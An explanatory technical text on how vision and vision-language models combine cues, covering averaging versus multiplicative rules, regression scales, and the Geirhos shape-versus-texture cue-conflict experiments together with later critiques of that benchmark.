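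An ordinary network gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a test of this rule has to get its variance from differences between images that contain the same cue. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested six vision-language models with images and text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to a source as it became more reliable, but their weighting changed only 11 to 82% as steeply as an ideal observer's would, and many of their answers copied the text.

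Xie and Alanwar also tested two families of robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One policy carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified it. When the scene's layout identified the task as well, the policy never followed an instruction that contradicted the layout. The other family followed the contradictory instruction in 28% of these trials and completed neither task in 42%.

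If two cues always agree during training, every way of dividing the weight between them fits the training data equally well. Researchers therefore can't infer the weights from accuracy on similar data and have to test the model on stimuli in which the cues conflict.

### Vetoes and multiplication

One alternative to averaging is a veto, in which one cue overrides another. An example is the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint. Two adults standing in its far corners seem to differ greatly in height because the false perspective overrides the knowledge that most adults are similar in size.

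In a factorial plot, a model that always ignores one cue produces lines that lie on top of each other. They are still parallel, since the rule is additive with a weight of zero for the ignored cue. If the model ignores a cue only when the cues differ widely, it averages them in some parts of the plot and follows one cue in others, so the lines bend.

The psychologist Dominic Massaro proposed a different alternative, the fuzzy logical model of perception, in which cues multiply. Let $a$ and $b$ be the support that each cue gives to an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of that answer is

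$$p = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If both cues give a support of 0.8, Massaro's multiplicative rule gives 0.94 and averaging gives 0.8. If one cue gives 0.8 and the other an uninformative 0.5, Massaro's rule gives 0.8 and averaging gives 0.65. Under multiplication, agreeing cues strengthen each other and an uninformative cue has no effect.

Researchers disagreed about which of the two kinds of rule better fitted data from Nicola Bruno and James Cutting, whose participants rated the depth in displays that varied in size, height, occlusion and motion. Bruno and Cutting found that an additive model fitted reasonably well. Massaro refitted the data and found that his model did better more often than not. Cutting and his colleagues replied that Massaro's model was so flexible that it could also fit random numbers.

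Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) argue in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* that ratings cannot show whether people add or multiply depth cues. An additive rule looks multiplicative if people's ratings grow exponentially with the depth they perceive, and a multiplicative rule looks additive if the ratings grow logarithmically. Landy and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to compare the depth of two displays, since a comparison depends much less on how people use numbers.

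The distinction between adding and multiplying can also disappear through a change of units. The odds of an answer are $p/(1-p)$, and under Massaro's rule they equal the product of the odds from the two cues. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-odds add:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

### Regression for yes-or-no answers

Logistic regression uses the log-odds scale to estimate cue weights from choices, such as whether a VLM picks the left or the right object as the closer one. With two cues $a$ and $b$, the model is

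$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A a + \beta_B b + \beta_{AB}\,ab$$

Software finds the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. $\beta_A$ is the effect of cue $a$ when $b$ is zero, and $\beta_{AB}$ is how much that effect changes per unit of $b$. If $\beta_{AB}$ is zero, the cues add on the log-odds scale.

Probit regression replaces the left side with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This follows from a simple account of how an observer chooses. Suppose the observer computes $w_A a + w_B b$, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the result, and the observer answers "left" if the total is above zero. Then

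$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A a + w_B b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Each coefficient is a weight divided by the noise. A noisier observer has smaller coefficients even if the weights are the same, so raw coefficients are a poor basis for comparing two models. The share $\beta_A/(\beta_A + \beta_B)$ cancels the noise if the two cues are in the same units and do not interact.

The choice of images also affects what researchers can learn about the rule. If a model always gives the same answer to some combination of cues, the log-odds are infinite, and researchers cannot tell from the data how strong the effect is. Yes-or-no answers can also hide the rule altogether. When each cue is either absent (0) or fully present (1), a model that answers yes if the average of two cues exceeds 0.75 gives the same answers as the AND rule, and one with a cutoff of 0.25 gives the same answers as the OR rule. To detect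 the averaging, researchers need images with intermediate cue strengths or the model's graded output.

### The verdict depends on the scale

An additive rule on one scale can produce an interaction on another. Suppose a model's log-odds are −3 with neither cue, −1 with either cue alone and 1 with both. Each cue adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731. Adding one cue raises the probability by 0.222 and adding the other raises it by a further 0.462, so the interaction is 0.24.

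The interaction measured in probabilities can also change sign even when the rule stays the same. In the next table, each cue always adds 2 to the log-odds, and only the starting log-odds differ.

| Log-odds: neither, either, both | Probability: neither, either, both | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1 | 0.047, 0.269, 0.731 | 0 | 0.24 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
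| 1, 3, 5 | 0.731, 0.953, 0.993 | 0 | −0.18 |

In the bottom row, the second cue has little effect on the probability only because the first has already brought it close to 1. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude instead that the cues substitute for each other there and reinforce each other in the top row.

Probit and log-odds scales are similar, but they don't give exactly the same results either. On the probit scale, the top row has a contrast of about 0.18. The same problem arises with depth networks that output inverse depth instead of metres, because effects that add in one unit generally don't add in the other.

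One good reason to use log-odds for classifiers is that an interaction in log-odds arises before the model converts its scores to probabilities. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the usual conversion makes the log-odds between two classes equal to the difference between their scores. But the right scale depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to know how often a system will fail when two cues are missing needs the interaction in probabilities.

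Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the responses. This happens when a cue raises the response if the other cue is absent and lowers it if the other is present, or when it has an effect in only one of these cases. But if both cues always raise the response, some order-preserving rescaling will make the four responses additive, so four images alone cannot establish whether an interaction comes from the combination rule or the response scale.

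Larger designs can test more strictly whether a model adds the cues. Let $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ be the contributions of three levels of each cue under an additive rule. If $a_2 + b_1 > a_1 + b_2$ and $a_3 + b_2 > a_2 + b_3$, adding the inequalities gives $a_3 + b_1 > a_1 + b_3$. A model whose responses follow the first two inequalities but not the third does not add the cues on any scale. In one of Anderson's examples, people chose a rod halfway in length between two others, and no order-preserving change of scale could make their responses additive. For greyness, such a change removed the interaction.

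### Small conflicts and large ones

Even on a good scale, the weights an experiment measures may apply only to the images it used. Landy and colleagues suggest that human vision averages cues that nearly agree but reduces the influence of a cue that differs widely from the rest. They compare this to a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. In ordinary scenes, cues differ a little because of noise, but a much larger difference probably means that one of them is wrong.

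Their method, perturbation analysis, therefore changes one cue slightly in an otherwise consistent scene. Let one cue indicate a depth $d$ and the other $d + \Delta$. The experimenter finds the depth $d'$ at which a consistent scene looks equally deep. The weight of the altered cue is

$$w = \frac{d' - d}{\Delta}$$

A car's size might indicate a distance of 20 metres while its height in the frame indicates 21. If a depth network gives this car the same estimate as a car whose size and height both indicate 20.7 metres, the weight of height is 0.7. Repeating the measurement with several values of $\Delta$ shows whether the weight stays constant.

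Landy, Maloney and Young reported the first experiments of this kind, on texture and motion, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. Participants compared pairs of textured cylinders that rocked back and forth on a screen. In one series, the motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 centimetres, while the texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 centimetres. Perceived depth rose linearly with the depth indicated by texture, and the slope gave texture a weight of 0.46.

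When the experimenters made one cue noisier, its weight fell. Sometimes the other cue's weight rose to compensate, but sometimes the two weights added up to clearly less than 1. Landy and colleagues suspect that in those cases people relied more on other signs of depth, such as the visible flatness of the screen. A low total can thus reveal a cue that the experimenter did not control, as long as the regression doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

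The evidence that large conflicts change the rule is mixed. In some experiments with stereo vision and motion, the weights changed as the conflict grew, but not in others. Barbara Dosher and colleagues found that an additive rule worked even for strong conflicts, although their participants reported only which way an object seemed to rotate, not how deep it looked. Landy and colleagues thought a proper test needs at least three strong cues, because with only two it is unclear which is the outlier.

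A single large conflict between cues can hide how a network normally combines them. For example, a network might give size and height equal weight when the distances they indicate differ by less than 5 metres, and otherwise follow height alone. The measured weight of height would then be 0.5 for a 2-metre conflict and 1 for a 20-metre conflict. Both measurements would be correct, but only the weight of 0.5 would describe what the network does with ordinary photographs, in which the cues roughly agree.

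Images with extreme cue conflicts, such as the shape of one animal with the texture of another, show which cue a network follows in that situation, but not whether it follows the same cue in ordinary images. Researchers can test this by reducing the conflict in steps, for example by blending the two textures, and checking whether each cue's weight stays the same.

### A common scale for the cues

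Comparing weights makes sense only if the cues are in the same units. Landy and colleagues call the conversion to common units "promotion", and they argue that the visual system also has to do it before it can average the cues. Motion parallax, the shift in the image when the observer moves, can give a distance in metres, but texture gives only the ratio between two distances, and occlusion gives only their order. Another cue has to supply the missing information, so cues must interact to some extent even if the final step is a plain average.

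Regression coefficients for size and height can't be compared directly because they use different units. The size coefficient might refer to a change of 10%, and the height coefficient to a shift of 10 pixels. Their ratio would change if the shift were 20 pixels. On a level road, both changes can be converted to metres of distance, which makes the coefficients comparable. For example, moving a car from 20 to 25 metres away makes its image 20% smaller and brings the point where its wheels meet the road 20% closer to the horizon.

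The zero point also needs care because the absence of a cue differs from a cue that indicates no depth, as Massaro pointed out in the dispute over Bruno and Cutting's data. A still picture contains no information from motion, but two objects of equal size in a picture are evidence that they are equally far away. If an experiment uses equal size as its "no size cue" condition, that condition therefore measures the effect of a conflict between cues instead of the effect of a missing cue.

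In object naming, shape and texture have no common physical unit, so an experimenter can adjust the strength of each cue until the network names objects equally well from either one alone. If the network still follows one cue more often when they conflict, the difference is not simply due to one cue being easier to recognise.

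## Cue-conflict images: texture against shape

The best-known cue-conflict experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), set an object's shape against its texture to decide between two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. The usual account is that the networks assemble edges into wheels, windows and finally whole cars, while the other is that local texture is enough. Earlier studies had found that networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been destroyed, but did badly on sketches. The patch-based BagNets also reached high accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

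Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised these far better than networks did. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore needed images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### A cat with elephant skin

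The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes. The classes were animals (cats, dogs, bears, elephants and birds), vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and everyday objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per class. For animals, these were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no obvious texture, so the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any picture that any of the four networks in the study misclassified, since a network might otherwise have ignored a texture simply because it could not recognise it.

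They combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had developed for repainting photographs in the style of an artwork. The software runs both pictures through a convolutional network. From the object photograph it keeps the feature maps of a later layer, which preserve the layout of the contours. From the texture picture it keeps a Gram matrix for each of several layers:

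$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The software then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble those of, say, a photo of a cat and its Gram matrices resemble those of elephant skin. The result looks like a cat with grey, wrinkled skin.

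Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. They excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class and analyzed the other 1,200.

### The same test for people and networks

Ten people took the main test. Each trial showed a small square for 300 milliseconds to hold their gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. (The main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only the appendix's 200 fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds.) The noise limits how much processing the brain can do after its first pass, to better match the networks, which make only one. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked to choose the object they saw, and were told that no answer was right or wrong.

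The networks classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them much narrower than "cat" or "dog". Geirhos and colleagues mapped these classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. "Tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

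Suppose a network classifies 100 conflict images and picks the shape class for 20, the texture class for 60 and some other class for 20. Its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The 20 answers that match neither cue don't affect the score, so a reader also needs to know how many there were. In the actual experiment, many answers matched neither cue, for people as well as networks, because style transfer made some objects hard to recognise.

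People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Three other networks trained on ImageNet also classified images by texture more often than by shape, as did one trained on Open Images, a different photo dataset.

In a control experiment with 32 other people, Geirhos and colleagues created the conflict without style transfer, by cutting texture pictures to the outline of an object. People again mostly followed the shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly than with style-transfer images. The researchers found these results harder to interpret, because the cut-outs separate shape from texture less cleanly. Still, the size of the preference evidently depends on how the experimenter produces the conflict.

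### Training on stylized images

If texture alone is enough to classify ImageNet, ordinary training does little to make a network learn shape. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, local texture no longer predicts the class, but the overall shape mostly survives. They used a faster style-transfer method than the one behind the test images, adjusting the average and spread of each feature map to match the painting's. Because the two methods differed, a network could not score highly on the test images just by learning one method's quirks.

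Tests with a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels confirmed that the repainting worked. On ImageNet, its top five predictions included the correct class 70.0% of the time. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, it scored only 10.0% on the same measure, while a ResNet-50, which can combine information from across the image, scored 79.0%.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture after ordinary training, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture. The stylized-trained network also performed well on ordinary photographs, with the correct class among its five best guesses 82.6% of the time. On the same measure, the ordinary network scored 16.4% on stylized images.

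The effects on accuracy and robustness depended on the mix of training images. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess was correct. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network locates objects in another set of photographs. The corruption error averages the network's errors across 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, so lower is better.

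| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues credit the gains to shape-based recognition. The table only partly supports this, because the network trained on stylized images alone had a strong shape bias but no advantage in any column. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but was worse on most kinds of blur, on changes in brightness and on JPEG compression. In a separate test with other distortions, it did better than the ordinary network on almost everything except blur. The clearest gains came from training on both ordinary and stylized images, which also doubled the number of images and made them more varied. Either change might have helped whether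 or not the network relied more on shape.

### Preference and weight

A heatmap of the elephant-skinned cat would probably highlight the animal's body, which contains both the cat's contours and the elephant's skin. The network's prediction is more informative because the two cues point to different classes, so the predicted class shows which cue the network used. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. That left almost nothing for any kind of cat, although the same network had classified the original photograph as a tabby.

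But *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the experiment measures which cue dominates when shape and texture conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

Two imaginary networks can have the same shape bias with very different weights. Suppose both follow the probit model described earlier, with weight $w_s$ for shape and $w_t$ for texture. The noise $\sigma$ now comes from the images, since some outlines and some textures are clearer than others. Because the two cues pull in opposite directions,

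$$\text{shape bias} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_s - w_t}{\sigma}\right)$$

A network with weights of 0.45 for shape and 0.55 for texture and a $\sigma$ of 0.13 has a shape bias of 22%. A second network with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a $\sigma$ of 0.78 has the same shape bias. In ordinary photographs, shape would contribute more than twice as much to the first network's score as to the second's.

Critics also dispute the test itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images whose supposed texture still contains recognisable contours. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that masking the background texture raises an ordinary network's score about as much as stylized training does.

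### Why ordinary training favours texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of this bias by varying how networks are trained. They first used Navon figures to test whether shape is harder to learn than texture. These are large letters built from small copies of another letter, so shape and texture differ only in scale. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data.

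A routine step in training partly explains the networks' preference for texture. Programmers usually train a network on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the three other networks they tried also shifted towards shape. All four lost accuracy on ImageNet.

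Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Random colour distortion, blur and noise together raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. It reached 48.7% when every crop had to cover at least 64% of the photograph, and 62.2% after stronger distortions and three times as much training. The network now matched the shape in 38.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, and the texture in 23.3%, down from 48.4%. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ImageNet but rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches.

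The training objective made less difference to shape bias than it first seemed to. SimCLR trains a network without labels to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of one photograph. The network's shape bias was 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR alters the photographs with blur and colour distortion. When Hermann and colleagues added the same alterations to training with labels, the shape bias rose to 40.4%, so the alterations explain the gain. Other objectives without labels gave shape biases of 14.4% to 32.3% on the same architecture.

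Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside the networks using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal states. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape class of conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture class 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Probes identified shape less accurately in the layers after that. A network that labels an image "elephant" may therefore still have represented the cat, which is another reason not to equate the shape bias with what a network can detect.

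Recent experiments suggest two further influences on whether models follow shape or texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn what images look like and sometimes also their labels, follow shape much more often than conventional convolutional networks. The preference also varies considerably between object classes. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks shifted markedly towards shape when their training included guidance from language. It used its own conflict images, based on the smaller TinyImageNet dataset, so its results are not directly comparable with scores on the original 1,200 images.

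### A developmental visual diet

Human infants start with blurred vision, little sensitivity to contrast and almost no colour vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They compiled measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training images. In the main version, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life. The images were blurred, faint in detail and nearly grey early in training, then gradually became normal. The networks were tested on full-quality images.

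Blur and colour are simple to adjust. For contrast, the software splits each image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes those whose strength is below a threshold

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

where $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strict the threshold is at birth and how fast it relaxes. At full sensitivity the threshold is zero and the software deletes nothing.

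A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions on the developmental diet with different settings. The most shape-biased version reached 90%, within the human range. A compromise version reached 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. The third reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained model, at 65.0%. The compromise settings also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

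Hermann and colleagues found that blur, noise and colour distortion help, and Lu and colleagues showed that the order of degradation also matters. When they presented the same degrees of degradation in random order, the network gave fewer shape answers than with the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with every combination of the three changes. Shape bias was 34% with none of them, 41% with blur alone, 44% with blur and colour, 73% with contrast alone, and 85% with all three. Contrast thus added 39 points without the other two changes and 41 points with them, so its effect was almost additive on this scale. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences may be due to chance. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that contrast matters more because the weak patterns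 that the contrast change removes carry mostly texture, while the strong ones outline the object.

The study also includes Grad-CAM heatmaps of the conflict images. For the network trained on the diet, the important regions were spread over the object's shape. For the ordinary network, they were small patches or areas scattered over the background. Style transfer covers the background with texture but leaves no part of the object there, so the location of the important regions suggests which cue the network used. Inside the object, the maps still don't show whether the network used shape or texture.

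Networks trained on the diet were also about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on images with the most severe noise, blur and bad weather. In pictures of scenes whose elements form a hidden shape, the most shape-biased version named the shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained on stylized images named it only 14.3% of the time, despite its high shape bias. Lu and colleagues caution that a high score on the conflict images does not guarantee shape-based vision.

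### Transformers and vision-language models

Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with self-attention in a ResNet-50 and found almost no change in shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%). But that network's attention covered only neighbourhoods of 7 by 7 positions, and both versions had the same training. Full vision transformers, which can relate distant patches, have generally been more shape-biased than convolutional networks. CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with their captions, raises the shape bias of transformers further. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) reported a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP transformer.

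*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) applied probes to 25 models, including the recent DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Many of the probes were accurate on texturized images as well as natural ones, so these models encode shape. But these probes, like those on AlexNet, don't show whether a model's answer would follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

Gavrikov and colleagues gave the original conflict images to 23 VLMs released in 2023 and early 2024. In one task, the VLM had to reply with the letter of the class, out of 16, that best described the image. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and separate software matched the caption to the nearest class. Four VLMs did not follow the multiple-choice instructions. The shape bias of the other 19 ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, and only GPT-4V was below 50%. GPT-4V also refused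 to answer about a tenth of the questions. For the VLMs that could do both tasks, the average shape bias was similar, at 63.9% with captions and 61.6% with multiple choice.

VLMs thus have a much stronger shape bias than a standard ResNet-50 (22%) and a much weaker one than people. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute part of this bias to the language model, but their results suggest that most of it comes from the image encoder. When they compared 11 VLMs with the encoders alone, the differences in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction.

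The language model seems to affect how the conflict is resolved. In the three VLMs whose internal probabilities the researchers could analyse, nearly all the probability went to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture classes were the top two answers in only 17.7% of cases. If the model averaged the two cues, the losing cue's class should usually come second. The result looks more like one cue suppressing the other than like an average, at least by the time the model answers.

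### Changing the preference with a prompt

Unlike a classifier, a VLM can be told which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". The texture prompt usually moved the answers noticeably towards texture, while the shape prompt often changed little. Synonyms of the two words also had an effect, so the effect did not depend on the exact wording.

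They then had a language model search for better prompts. It proposed a wording, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried again. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question. Some of the prompts found in the search lowered it to 49% and others raised it to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the prompts might have less effect on new images, though a better search might find stronger prompts. A related VLM with a larger language model was no easier to steer with prompts.

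The image encoder in such a VLM does not receive the prompt, so the instruction can only change how the language model uses the encoder's output. The shift towards texture means that this output contained usable information about both texture and shape.

People respond to instructions in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues tested two more groups of ten people on the same images. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like people given neutral instructions. The group told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, down from 96%.

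Prompts had a smaller effect on another pair of cues. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another and measured how often a VLM named the class of the first. With the best prompts, this rate ranged only from 32.9% to 38.6% for InternVL-Chat 1.1 and from 48.7% to 54.5% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

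## Whether the shape-bias score measures what it claims

A network's shape-bias score depends partly on how the experimenter makes the conflict images and counts the answers. Critics have found faults in both steps, and some affect which networks appear to rely on shape.

### Shapes inside the textures

Style transfer is meant to copy only the texture of the second picture, but it also copies colours and pieces of outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* gives the example of a boat with the texture of chairs. A network that classifies this image as a chair may have used part of a chair's outline, or the chairs' colour.

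Geirhos and colleagues originally defined a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Their pictures of many bottles qualify, although each bottle has its own shape. Since this definition allows a texture to contain bottle outlines, a texture answer doesn't show that the network ignored shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* looked for leakage by ranking the classes by how well networks recognised them. The ranking for the shape cue in the conflict images resembled the one for edge drawings but not the one for silhouettes. The ranking for the texture cue partly resembled those for pictures that contain only shape. This is weak evidence of leakage, because classes that are easy to recognise in any form would also produce similar rankings.

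Style transfer also doesn't control how strong each cue is, so the blend can hide one of the source pictures even though the networks had recognised both. In one image, a keyboard has almost disappeared under elephant skin. When 22 people labelled conflict images for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, they named the correct shape class 78% of the time and the correct texture class only 42%.

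This suggests another explanation for one of the original results. People still mostly chose the shape class when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape, and the researchers concluded that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore. Some participants may instead have failed to recognise the texture.

### Texture in the background

In the image of the cat with elephant skin, the background is also elephant skin. Convolutional networks collect evidence from all over the image, so they get evidence for "elephant" from many more places than evidence for "cat".

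In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background of the conflict images to white in six steps. They also replaced the naming task with one from research on children. A network received a reference image, an image with the same shape and an image with the same texture. If its internal representation of the reference was closer to that of the shape match, the trial was classed as a shape decision. Every trial counted toward the score, unlike in the original.

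An ordinary ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white background. Two vision transformers and a network trained on video from a child's head camera reached 70 to 80%. A ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100%.

These percentages partly reflect the new task. The matching shapes occupied the same pixels, and even an untrained ResNet-50 usually chose the shape match. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. They also repeated the fading experiment with the original naming task, using the networks trained with labels, and found a very similar pattern.

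*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested 86 networks on the masked images, using a version of the score that corrects for how well each network recognises shapes. Masking raised the scores substantially, about as much as stylized training did, even though masking teaches a network nothing about shape. A white background also makes the object's outline clearer, so removing texture may not explain the whole increase. Whatever the cause, changing only the background can greatly change a network's score.

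Geirhos and colleagues partly answered this with a control experiment that used texture cut-outs on white backgrounds. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images still chose shape more often than the ordinary ResNet-50, so the difference between the two networks did not depend on a textured background.

### Silhouettes on the buttons

The way participants answered may also have skewed the human scores towards shape. They clicked on silhouette icons, which show an elephant's outline, for example, but not its skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that participants who were unsure may have looked for the icon that matched the outline they had just seen.

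In the original experiment, participants first named all 16 categories and then practised on 320 ordinary photographs, so they knew what each icon meant. But the groups with special instructions used the same icons, so comparing them with the main group cannot show the icons' effect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* used written class names in its own study of 20 people, but its images contained no conflicting cues, so that study doesn't measure the effect either.

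The icons probably don't account for most of the human preference for shape. From about age two, children extend a new word for an object to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same colour, size or texture. The experiments that show this often use physical objects and involve no icons. The icons also can't explain the networks' preference for texture, since they aren't part of the networks' input.

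### A ratio of two accuracies

The shape bias doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape class in 8% of conflict images and the texture class in 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20%. The score also rises if a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

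Geirhos and colleagues plotted the shape bias beside the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture, so the shape-bias ratio is misleading mainly when later studies use it alone to compare networks.

### Sixteen possible answers

The test considers only the ImageNet classes that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the test discards "rabbit" and records "cat". The network gets credit for recognising a cat, although its first guess was wrong.

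*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* measured the effect on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When all 1,000 classes counted, the networks on average named the correct shape in 4% of the conflict images and the correct texture in 21%. With the restricted classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. These restricted figures are puzzling because they imply a shape bias of about 40%, but the study lists scores below 30% for 13 of its 14 convolutional networks.

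The restriction changes some networks' shape bias more than others'. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 22% with the restriction and 18% or 19% without it, depending on which of the study's tables is used. One network in the study goes from 74% to 90%. There is still a good argument for the restriction when comparing networks with people, because people also had only 16 options and the comparison needs the same options for both. Studying what a network does in normal use, however, requires all 1,000 classes.

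### Separate images for shape and texture

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It defines texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of different sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. Shape includes the overall outline and the distinctive details within it, which distinguish an iPod from a comic book even though both are rectangles.

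The benchmark has 20 classes. People identify ten of them, such as clocks and hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral, mainly by texture. The researchers collected 300 pictures per class, or 6,000 in total, mostly from the web. For the shape classes, software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. The researchers then removed faulty images by hand, although the main results were similar without this step.

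No image contains two conflicting cues. The benchmark instead measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, using the rank of the correct class among all the network's guesses:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

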